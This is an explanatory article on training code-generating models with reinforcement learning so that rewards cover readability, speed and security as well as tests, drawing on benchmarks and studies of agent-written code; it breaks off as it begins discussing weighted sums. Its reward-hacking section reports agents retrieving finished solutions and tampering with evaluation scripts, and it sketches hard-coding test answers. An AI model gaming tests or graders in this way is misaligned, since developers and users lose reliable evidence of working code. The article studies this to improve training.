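# Training code-generating models with reinforcement learning on functional and non-functional requirements together

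## Functional tests, other requirements and how reinforcement learning uses them

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For models that write code, developers have mostly taken the score from tests, which run the code and compare its results with known answers. But people also want programs to be readable, fast, secure and easy to change without breaking them. Researchers have begun to include these requirements in the score, which has proved harder than rewarding correctness.

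Take a small request: write a Python function that receives a list of email addresses and returns the ones that occur more than once, in the order in which they first appear. Three tests check it. An empty list must give an empty list, `["a", "b", "a"]` must give `["a"]`, and `["b", "a", "a", "b"]` must give `["b", "a"]`. This program passes all three:

```python
from collections import Counter

def repeated(addresses):
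    counts = Counter(addresses)
    return [address for address, n in counts.items() if n > 1]
```

So does this one:

```python
def repeated(l):
    r = []
    for i in range(len(l)):
        f = 0
        for j in range(len(l)):
            if l[i] == l[j]:
                f = f + 1
        if f > 1:
            if not (l[i] in r):
                r.append(l[i])
    return r
```

The short program goes through the list once, counts each address and keeps those with a count above one. The tangled program compares every address with every address in the list. Nobody would notice the difference with four addresses, but 100,000 addresses require ten billion comparisons. The tangled program is also harder to change safely. If the owner later wants `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com` to count as the same address, the short program only needs to convert each address to lower case before counting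 it. In the tangled program, the obvious fix is to change the comparison in the inner loop, but a programmer who changes only that line gets a function that returns both spellings, because the later check against `r` still treats them as different.

A functional requirement specifies what a program must do, such as returning the repeated addresses in the right order. Running tests is the usual way to check it. A non-functional requirement specifies how well the program must do it, including how fast and secure it must be and how easy its code must be to read and change. The two programs meet the same functional requirement but differ in almost every other respect.

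The standard vocabulary for these qualities comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition lists nine characteristics of software quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, applies four of them to source code. Functional suitability is correctness, which tests measure. Maintainability covers naming, structure, complexity, style and documentation, and so includes readability. Performance efficiency is running time and memory use relative to a reference solution. Security is the absence of exploitable weaknesses, which researchers classify using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. The address function is unlikely to have a security hole, but a function that looked addresses up in a database could easily have one. If it pasted each address directly into the query, an attacker could enter a database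 command instead of an address, and tests with ordinary addresses would still pass.

Models do write code that works but falls short in these other ways. On BaxBench, a set of tasks for building web back ends, researchers could break into around half of each model's correct programs, according to Kadam. On EffiBench, another benchmark, GPT-4's solutions took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written ones. Because GPT-4 is now old, Kadam also tested thirteen current models, and found that maintainability and security rose with general capability but efficiency did not. Despite the better security scores, frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten on SusVibes, which uses tasks from real repositories.

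### The training loop

In test-only training, the reward depends only on whether the generated code passes its tests. One round goes like this:

1. The training software picks a task and gives the model the prompt, for instance the request about email addresses.
2. The model writes several programs for that one prompt, say eight. It picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the eight programs differ.
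3. The software runs each program against the tests, in an isolated environment where a bad program can do no damage.
4. Each program gets a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any.
5. The software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that programs with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

The loop needs a large supply of tasks with tests, but no worked solutions for the model to copy. The code-hosting site GitHub has plenty of raw material for such tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's model developers, the Qwen Team (2026), start from a pull request (a proposed change to a code base) that addresses a reported problem and that the project has already accepted. Their software separates the fix from its tests and restores the repository to its state before the fix. It then builds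 a container, a self-contained copy of the project that can run anywhere, with a script that runs the tests and outputs pass or fail. The script must fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied. This shows that the tests respond to the fix, but not that they match the written instruction.

On tasks like these, the model works as an agent, meaning it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps before the script checks the result. The whole session then replaces the single program in the training loop.

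The weight update in step 5 uses a number for each program, its advantage: how much better or worse its reward is than average. An older training method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates what reward to expect with a second network, which is often about as large as the model itself, as Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, point out. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the second network and takes the average over the answers that the model has just given to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ programs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of program $i$ in its simplest form is

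$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

If two of eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25. The passing programs get an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r} .$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ puts all groups on one scale, so a task that one program in eight solves counts about as much as a task that half of them solve. It also magnifies small differences between rewards, which is harmless when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

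When all the rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Because the update multiplies each program's contribution by its advantage, the model learns nothing about the task from a problem that all eight attempts fail or all eight solve. GRPO's loss usually has another term that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and that term still acts, but it contains no information about the task.

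Suppose the two passing programs in the group of eight are the short one and the tangled one from above. Both get +0.75, so the update makes both more likely with the same weight, even though the tangled one makes ten billion comparisons. If all eight programs pass, there is no update, even if some are clean, others are tangled, and a user would care about the difference. Adding more terms to the reward is the obvious way to break such ties.

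Test-only training could still affect code quality indirectly. Tangled code may fail more often on long tasks, in which case rewarding correctness would favour clear code a little. Training may also make code worse. Kadam cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found a bias in GRPO that makes a model's answers longer, especially the wrong ones, but knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning also means longer code.

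### What tests have achieved as a reward

Similarity to a reference text works badly as an automatic score for code, though it was the natural candidate before tests and researchers already used it for machine translation. Changing `n > 1` to `n > 0` in the short program above alters one character but makes the function return every address in the list. The tangled program gives the right answers even though it shares hardly a line with the short one. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that textual similarity does not reliably indicate correctness, whereas unit tests measure it directly.

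A computer can also run thousands of tests in the time a person takes to read one program. A well-built test gives the same result on the same code every time, and a failure is hard to dispute. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and concludes that running the code, where possible, gives the most faithful reward. It adds that such a reward doesn't depend on another model, whereas a learned judge can drift as models change.

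CodeRL (Le et al., 2022) combined graded penalties for failing programs with a critic, a second model that learned to predict how a program would do on the tests. The main problem at that stage was that most attempts failed and so gave the model little to learn from. PPO-Coder (2023) therefore added partial credit for structural similarity to a reference solution, and RLEF (2024) let the model revise its program after reading the test results.

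Scores on functional benchmarks have risen much higher since then. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from GitHub projects, and unit tests decide whether a model's fix counts. Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.00% as of September 1, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 76.4% with the same minimal agent software, and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4%. GLM 5.3 Flash reaches 92% at about two cents a task. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so little is left to measure. OpenAI had already stopped using it in February 2026 because material from the benchmark had ended up in training data (contamination).

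DeepSWE avoids much of that problem because the company Datacurve wrote its 113 long tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. The tasks span 91 repositories and five programming languages. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the hand-written checks test what the program does rather than how it is implemented. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. In November 2026, *DeepSWE 1.1* on the tracker LLM Reference listed Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 79.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 77.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%. The models did not all use the same agent software, so a gap of a point or two means little.

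Coding ability has not hit a ceiling. Google DeepMind lists newer benchmarks on which the best of five frontier models scored 65.5% (FrontierSWE 2) and 9.6% (SWE-sweep). None of these scores separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models and better data, but they do show that current models pass most of the tests on tasks that no model could have solved a few years ago. This is a problem for training, because the more often a model passes, the more groups consist entirely of passing programs, and such groups produce no update. The Qwen Team call this signal saturation.

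### Proxies, verifiers and reward hacking

No software can directly measure what a user wants, so a reward has to use a measurable proxy. The verifier, which produces the score during training, can be a test suite, a program that inspects code for defects, a judge model, or a user who reacts to the result. *The Verification Horizon* compares verifiers on three properties. Scalability is whether training can get enough scores with modest resources. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the score reflects. Robustness is whether the score stays reliable while a model trains to raise it.

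Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent". A judge model can assess more of the intent at the same scale, but a stronger model in training learns to exploit it. Expert reviewers are faithful to the intent and hard to fool, but nobody can hire enough of them to score the output of a training run.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For the address function, the crudest hack would be three `if` statements that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. That program would earn a reward of 1 without handling any other input. A weak test can also pass code with an ordinary bug, which training then rewards too. The Qwen Team count both as false positives but reserve the term reward hacking for cases where the agent actively exploits a leak or a loophole.

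They found a good deal of it in their own training. Before the run, they had removed later commits from the repositories' histories, since those could contain the fix, and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. The agent still retrieved a finished solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of the model's attempts overall. It tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.25% of attempts, and only 41.47% of those passed. This doesn't prove that tampering is useless, since an agent may tamper mainly when it is already stuck. Retrieving solutions is more worrying for training because it is associated with higher reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens behavior associated with reward.

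The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored what the agents did during each attempt. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two rates share a denominator, the total pass rate fell by nearly eight points, so the model would have looked worse to anyone who tracked only that figure.

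The Qwen Team regard reward hacking as an inevitable result of long optimisation against an imperfect proxy. Their figures show that developers can reduce it almost to zero for a given model and a known set of tricks. But the claim of inevitability is about the next model, which may find new tricks, so one round of monitoring can't confirm or refute it.

### Why the other requirements are harder to reward

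All of this concerns correctness, and functional tests are an unusually good proxy for it. Speed, security and maintainability are harder to reward, and the difficulties need different remedies.

Some qualities have no agreed measure. Maintainability is the clearest case, because it concerns changes that nobody has made yet. Researchers count an analyser's warnings, compute complexity scores or ask a judge model, and the results can contradict each other. When Kadam had models revise their code in response to an analyser's warnings, the number of warnings fell, yet a judge model rated the revised code lower for every model in the test. Without an agreed measure, there is no way to tell whether the code became more maintainable, and running the analyser more often would not help. Kadam also quotes a review by Ehsani and colleagues of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later,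 which found that "no standardized benchmarks or LLM-specific metrics yet exist".

Running time has an agreed measure, seconds, but it is noisy because the same program takes slightly longer when the machine is busy. Suppose that two equally fast programs pass their tests but are timed at 1.00 and 1.02 seconds. If the reward is speed and these two make up the group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one really were twice as fast. Such errors average out over many groups, but this requires more training. Counting the instructions the processor executes is less noisy than timing, but the two measures don't always agree. In about half of Kadam's comparisons, techniques for faster code shortened the running time without improving the instruction count. Some of these speedups may be noise and some may be real, since a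 program can also run faster by using memory better.

Users also have requirements they never state. The request for repeated addresses didn't give the length of the list. The tangled program is fast enough for a club with forty members but useless for a company with a million customers. Measuring its running time exactly would not show which user made the request, or how much clarity that user would give up for speed. Researchers call such a task underspecified, meaning that its description leaves open choices the user cares about. According to *The Verification Horizon*, people often can't spell out everything they expect until a bad result shows them what they left out. In real projects, much of the intent is also in offline discussions, old conventions and the expectations of maintainers. Better measurement can't supply the missing information, because the user has it, and a training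 task built from an old pull request usually has no user to ask.

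## Code that passes its tests, judged by maintainers and by later changes

The user behind an old pull request may be unreachable, but the project usually still has maintainers. They decide which changes to merge, know the project's unwritten conventions, and have to maintain the code they accept. Their judgments of code that has passed its tests give a rough measure of how much the tests miss.

### What maintainers accept

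In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of changes to the code). Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted a patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

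Reviewers are inconsistent, so they would reject some patches even if every patch were good. To estimate how many, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their main code. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the benchmark's automatic grader counted as rejected. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the grader's pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. By the adjusted figures, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

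Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of good patches by chance and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted rate is too high. If they recognised some of the human patches, which had been public for years, and accepted them for that reason, the adjusted rate is too low. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 problems, and they found only one problem where it had failed a valid solution.

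The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are bugs that the tests missed, so only part of the gap is about non-functional requirements.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts moved from failing the grader to having only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models.

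The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell from these data whether the project was more demanding or the reviewer was.

The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had one attempt each. Human contributors can revise a patch after review and resubmit it, so the comparison with people is unequal, and METR explicitly doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better prompts might have removed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also didn't have continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every proposed change. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference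 was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That is too uncertain to say whether the gap was growing.

### FrontierCode and the models of late 2026

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark from maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than twenty open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A model also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a new human contributor would.

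Each task has a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code, such as wrong behaviour, a serious slowdown or changes to unrelated files. The others cover matters like style and readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One that passes them all gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so it can still lose points for clumsy code.

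Ordinary tests check most of the behaviour. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A judge model scores qualities that no program can check, and another model adapts the hidden tests to valid solutions that use different function names. To find loopholes, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might.

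One task from a C++ project asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to be used for every warning the program prints. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line but sent the rest straight to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. The output is correct because `LOG_WARNING()` also writes to standard error. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to standard error, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

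In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has newer results for two versions of the benchmark:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
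| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Models clearly improved between June and October, though the benchmark's rules also changed a little. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for instance by looking up a solution. Version 2.0 is harder because its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, its tasks have 43% more blockers, and many of its criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a sibling function, the agent should fix both.

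Gemini 4 Argon scored nearly four points above GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, which tests only behaviour, but 16.5 points below it on FrontierCode 2.0, which adds maintainers' demands. Those demands may not fully explain the reversal, because the two benchmarks also use different tasks and agent software. But a ranking based on tests evidently can't replace one based on what maintainers would merge.

FrontierCode scores, like METR's gap, combine bugs, poor thoroughness and poor style in one number, so a score of 45.5% doesn't show how much of the shortfall is about readability. A blocker like the one for `LOG_WARNING()` also depends on a prediction that somebody will change the function and that the change will go wrong. A more direct test is to make later changes and see whether they go wrong.

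### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents do this with programs the agents had written themselves. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's required external behavior, and the tests are hidden, so the agent has to choose the internal structure itself.

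One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Then it must handle JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, then apply automatic fixes, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have much more to rewrite than one that starts with a general interface for adding languages.

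Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function branches or loops. Each function $f$ gets a mass that grows with its complexity $CC(f)$ and its number of lines $SLOC(f)$:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}, \qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)} .$$

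Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 16 and ten nine-line helper functions of complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 160 and the helpers have a combined mass of 60, so erosion is 160/220, or 0.73. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Neither measure is a general test of readability. The tangled address function from the start has two loops and three `if` statements, which gives it a complexity of 6. That is below the threshold, so it adds nothing to erosion, even though it is slow and awkward to change.

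None of the fifteen models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This criterion is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints stay in force, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. GPT 5.5 passed all the tests for new features at 28.1% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem with eight checkpoints, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding near-identical branches for new options instead of writing a helper.

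For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Per step, the agents' code also got worse about five times as fast in erosion and about seven times as fast in verbosity. The difference in averages is more convincing than the difference in rates, because the two kinds of step may involve very different amounts of work. A step for the agents is a whole new specification, whereas a step for the human projects is the change between two commits (saved changes) from a random sample of up to thirty in the project's history.

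Prompts asking for better code improved its overall quality but generally didn't slow its decline from one checkpoint to the next. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, such as verbosity and over-engineering, and another required a written plan before any code. With the list, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Across models and prompts, however, the code still got worse by about 1.3 points per checkpoint, much as it did without the prompts. The only exception was GPT 5.4 with the list. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The share of checkpoints that passed every test fell by 2.4 points with the list and by 3.6 points with the plan.

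It isn't clear why instructions don't slow the decay, but a refactoring experiment in *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) suggests one possible reason. When the agent was told only to "improve maintainability", renaming variables made up 41–57% of its edits, and fewer than half of the runs improved the code's measured quality. When a tool identified specific defects and their locations, the agent restructured the code much more, for example by moving part of a long function into a new one, but this raised the risk of breaking something. Agents may therefore respond to a general request for clean code with safe, shallow edits. The list of bad habits in SlopCodeBench was more specific than a general request, though, so this can only be part of the explanation.

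SlopCodeBench doesn't show that eroded code causes later failures. Success rates fall as the problems go on, but the later specifications may simply be harder, and the benchmark never gave an agent the same checkpoint with cleaner starting code. The closest it comes to that experiment is varying the prompt. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5 produced code with less than half the erosion but passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints, compared with 14.8% without the list. If tangled code were a serious obstacle for the agents, one would expect the cleaner programs to be easier to extend. But the prompt may also have distracted the model from correctness, which would hide any such benefit.

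### Whether readable code matters when agents maintain it

If agents do most of the maintenance, one can argue that training should reward code that works and stop rewarding readability. People value clear names and short functions because human memory is limited and reading is slow, but an agent can read a whole file in seconds, however repetitive it is. The opposing view is that confusing code also misleads agents, so shortcuts will cause failures later, whoever maintains the code.

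Two groups have tested this by giving an agent the same task twice, starting from human-written code once and agent-written code once. Their results partly conflict.

#### CodeThread

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built CodeThread, a framework that turns an ordinary benchmark problem into two steps. First, they delete the bodies of the functions that the problem involves, keeping the names and parameters, and an agent rewrites the missing code. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests for existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the original problem, so that the problem remains to be solved. In the second step, the agent tries to solve it, starting from either the human code or the agent's replacement. The task, model and tests are the same in both cases.

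The study used 1,377 problems from four benchmarks and ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the problems that all four models could attempt, success was lower with agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Averaged over the models, the drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Some of the individual figures are fragile. GPT-5 lost 12.5 points on FeatBench, but the models had only 16 problems in common there, so the drop amounts to two problems. Each combination also ran only once per problem.

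To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined the 454 cases where the two starting points led to different outcomes. In 64.3% of them, only the human code led to success. They fitted a regression to 405 of these cases to see which features predicted the outcome. Differences in the complexity or length of the starting code had almost no relationship with the outcome, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship. But when the agent's code handled invalid input or errors differently from the human code, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

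Suppose the human code raises an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty value. Both pass the existing tests because no test covers a missing attribute. The next task includes a test that checks for the error, and the agent's code fails it. A reader might well call this a hidden bug rather than poor maintainability, since it would not show up in any complexity score, and renaming variables or splitting functions wouldn't fix it.

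This mechanism explains only some of the failures. A judge model traced the failed test to such a difference in 20.6% of the instances it examined, and Patel and colleagues could not identify why 74.4% failed. The regression also does not rule out a role for structure in larger programs, because the agents rewrote only three to four functions per task on average, with names and parameters already fixed, and had little opportunity to make bad architectural decisions.

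#### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer sequences. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, and each episode consists of three real maintenance tasks in their original order. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' changes for the earlier tasks and once from its own. Before using an episode, the researchers replayed the developers' changes and checked that the tests of earlier tasks kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. Therefore, if an earlier test fails in an agent's run, the agent's code caused the failure.

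Five coding systems, each tested with two underlying models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often when they built on their own work, and the drop appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. When earlier tasks' tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance alone can't account for the later gaps.

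Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's own starting code still passed the earlier tests. The percentages are the shares of later tasks after which both the new and the earlier tests passed:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
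| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Earlier tests pass, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

So in two-thirds of the pairs, the agent was building on its own faulty code, and it almost never fixed that code. Some of the 21.9 points follow from the definition, because an old failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But the agents also solved the *new* task 7.6 points less often in these cases. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. It split the string in a way that removed the line endings, which broke the function. In the next task, it had to make another part of the program accept strings, and it copied the approach from its own faulty code. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' correct version.

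When the earlier tests passed, the agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points). Pan and colleagues conclude that the technical debt agents leave is mostly broken behaviour, and they advise teams to rerun old tests after every change rather than review agent code for style.

The first half of that advice is well supported. Agents in the experiment couldn't see the hidden tests, but agents in a real project can usually run the tests from earlier tasks, and a training reward could easily include them. The data don't establish the second half. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that the researchers selected the clean cases rather than creating them by repairing a random selection of broken code. The clean cases were easier to begin with. Even when agents started from the developers' code,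 they succeeded in 54.3% of these cases, compared with 23.7% of the cases where the earlier tests had failed. Nobody knows how agents would have done on the harder tasks if their code had been repaired first.

The code in SWE-Maintain was also still mostly written by people. The median project had 1,744 lines, and the developers' median change was 17 lines in a single file. The experiment therefore tests whether one or two agent-written changes make a mostly human-written code base harder to work with. In SlopCodeBench, agents wrote all the code, and decay could build up over up to eight checkpoints. SWE-Maintain's results also got worse over time, as the gap on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third.

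Pan and colleagues also found that none of the properties they tested in the agents' changes predicted later failures, including size, complexity and how much other code depended on the changes. But the agent failed on its own code and succeeded on the developers' in only 36 of the 619 clean cases, so the estimate for complexity is compatible with anything from a tenfold reduction in the odds of failure to a fivefold increase. However, where an agent failed when starting from the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed when starting from its own if its earlier change had been less complex than the developers'. The researchers treat all these results as exploratory.

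One of their case studies fits less well with the advice to ignore style. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the current task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. The developers later added code that relied on the old name, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. A careful reviewer might have objected to the narrow fix. But the later code was written to fit the developers' solution, which puts any different solution at a disadvantage, even a good one.

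#### How far the two experiments disagree

In CodeThread, agent code that had passed its tests still led to more failures, whereas in SWE-Maintain the disadvantage disappeared once the tests passed. These results conflict less than they appear to. For the new task alone, SWE-Maintain's clean cases show a difference of −1.1 points with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so the drop could be almost as large as CodeThread's average of 4 points for bug fixes. In CodeThread, the agent also rewrites the functions that the next task involves, so any oddity in them is likely to affect that task. In SWE-Maintain, 61% of the later tasks touch a file that an earlier one changed, and the rest may not involve the agent's code at all. The two experiments also used different models.

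Both experiments suggest that how code behaves matters more than how it looks, at least for small changes and agent maintainers. Much of the identifiable damage came from code that did the wrong thing in situations the visible tests didn't cover, and more thorough tests would have caught more of these problems. Neither experiment found that high complexity scores predicted failure, which weakens the case for rewarding low scores to help future agents. The question remains open for large programs written entirely by agents, because these studies did not compare a tangled version with a clean one that behaved identically.

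Studies of real projects haven't settled the matter either. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes studies that disagree about how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. One found that human-written lines outlast those of every agent it covered, and another found that developers change some agents' code less often than human code. The studies differ in how they identify an author and whether they compare code within a project or across projects, so differences in measurement may explain the disagreement. Survival is an ambiguous sign of quality anyway, because developers leave code alone both when it is good and when they don't understand it.

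Agents also differ from one another. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), the median change by Claude Code nested its logic four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for humans, and its pull requests were much larger. The median change contained no comments for Codex, Devin and humans. A general statement about the readability of agent code may therefore be false for a particular agent. It can also go out of date quickly, since maintainability rose with capability among Kadam's thirteen models.

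All of these experiments leave out human readers. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend agent-written code, but that would have required recruiting many developers. Agents also did all the later work in SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain. A team whose members still review changes, track down faults at night or answer for security has reasons to want readable code regardless of how well agents cope with less readable code. The best evidence supporting that preference is the judgement of maintainers, who rejected working patches because they expected the patches to cause problems later.

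## Combining several requirements in one reward

GRPO's update uses one advantage per program, so a developer who wants training to favour code that maintainers would accept must merge the test result and the other scores into a single number. With a poor formula, training can make the model more likely to write an empty file and less likely to write a working program.

Suppose a model writes four programs for one task. Each program gets a test score of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Each also gets a quality score between 0 and 1 from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it and deducts points for the problems it finds.

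- The empty program contains no code. It fails the tests, but the analyser finds nothing wrong with it, so its quality score is 1.0.
- The untidy program works and has a quality score of 0.2.
- The good program works and has a quality score of 0.8.
- The broken program fails the tests and has a quality score of 0.3.

The table shows the advantages that several formulas produce. Every row except the last subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

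| Reward | Empty | Untidy | Good | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Weighted sum: tests + 2 × quality | +0.35 | −0.25 | +0.95 | −1.05 |
| Correctness gate: tests × (1 + quality) | −0.75 | +0.45 | +1.05 | −0.75 |
| Strict priority, scored by rank | −0.50 | +0.50 | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Threshold: tests, if quality is at least 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
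| Separate normalisation, equal weights | +0.27 | −0.12 | +1.67 | −1.82 |

Test-only training gives the untidy program and the good one the same reward. All the other formulas give the good program the highest reward, and they differ mainly in how they reward the empty program.

### Weighted sums

The simplest formula adds the scores, with a weight $w$ for quality:

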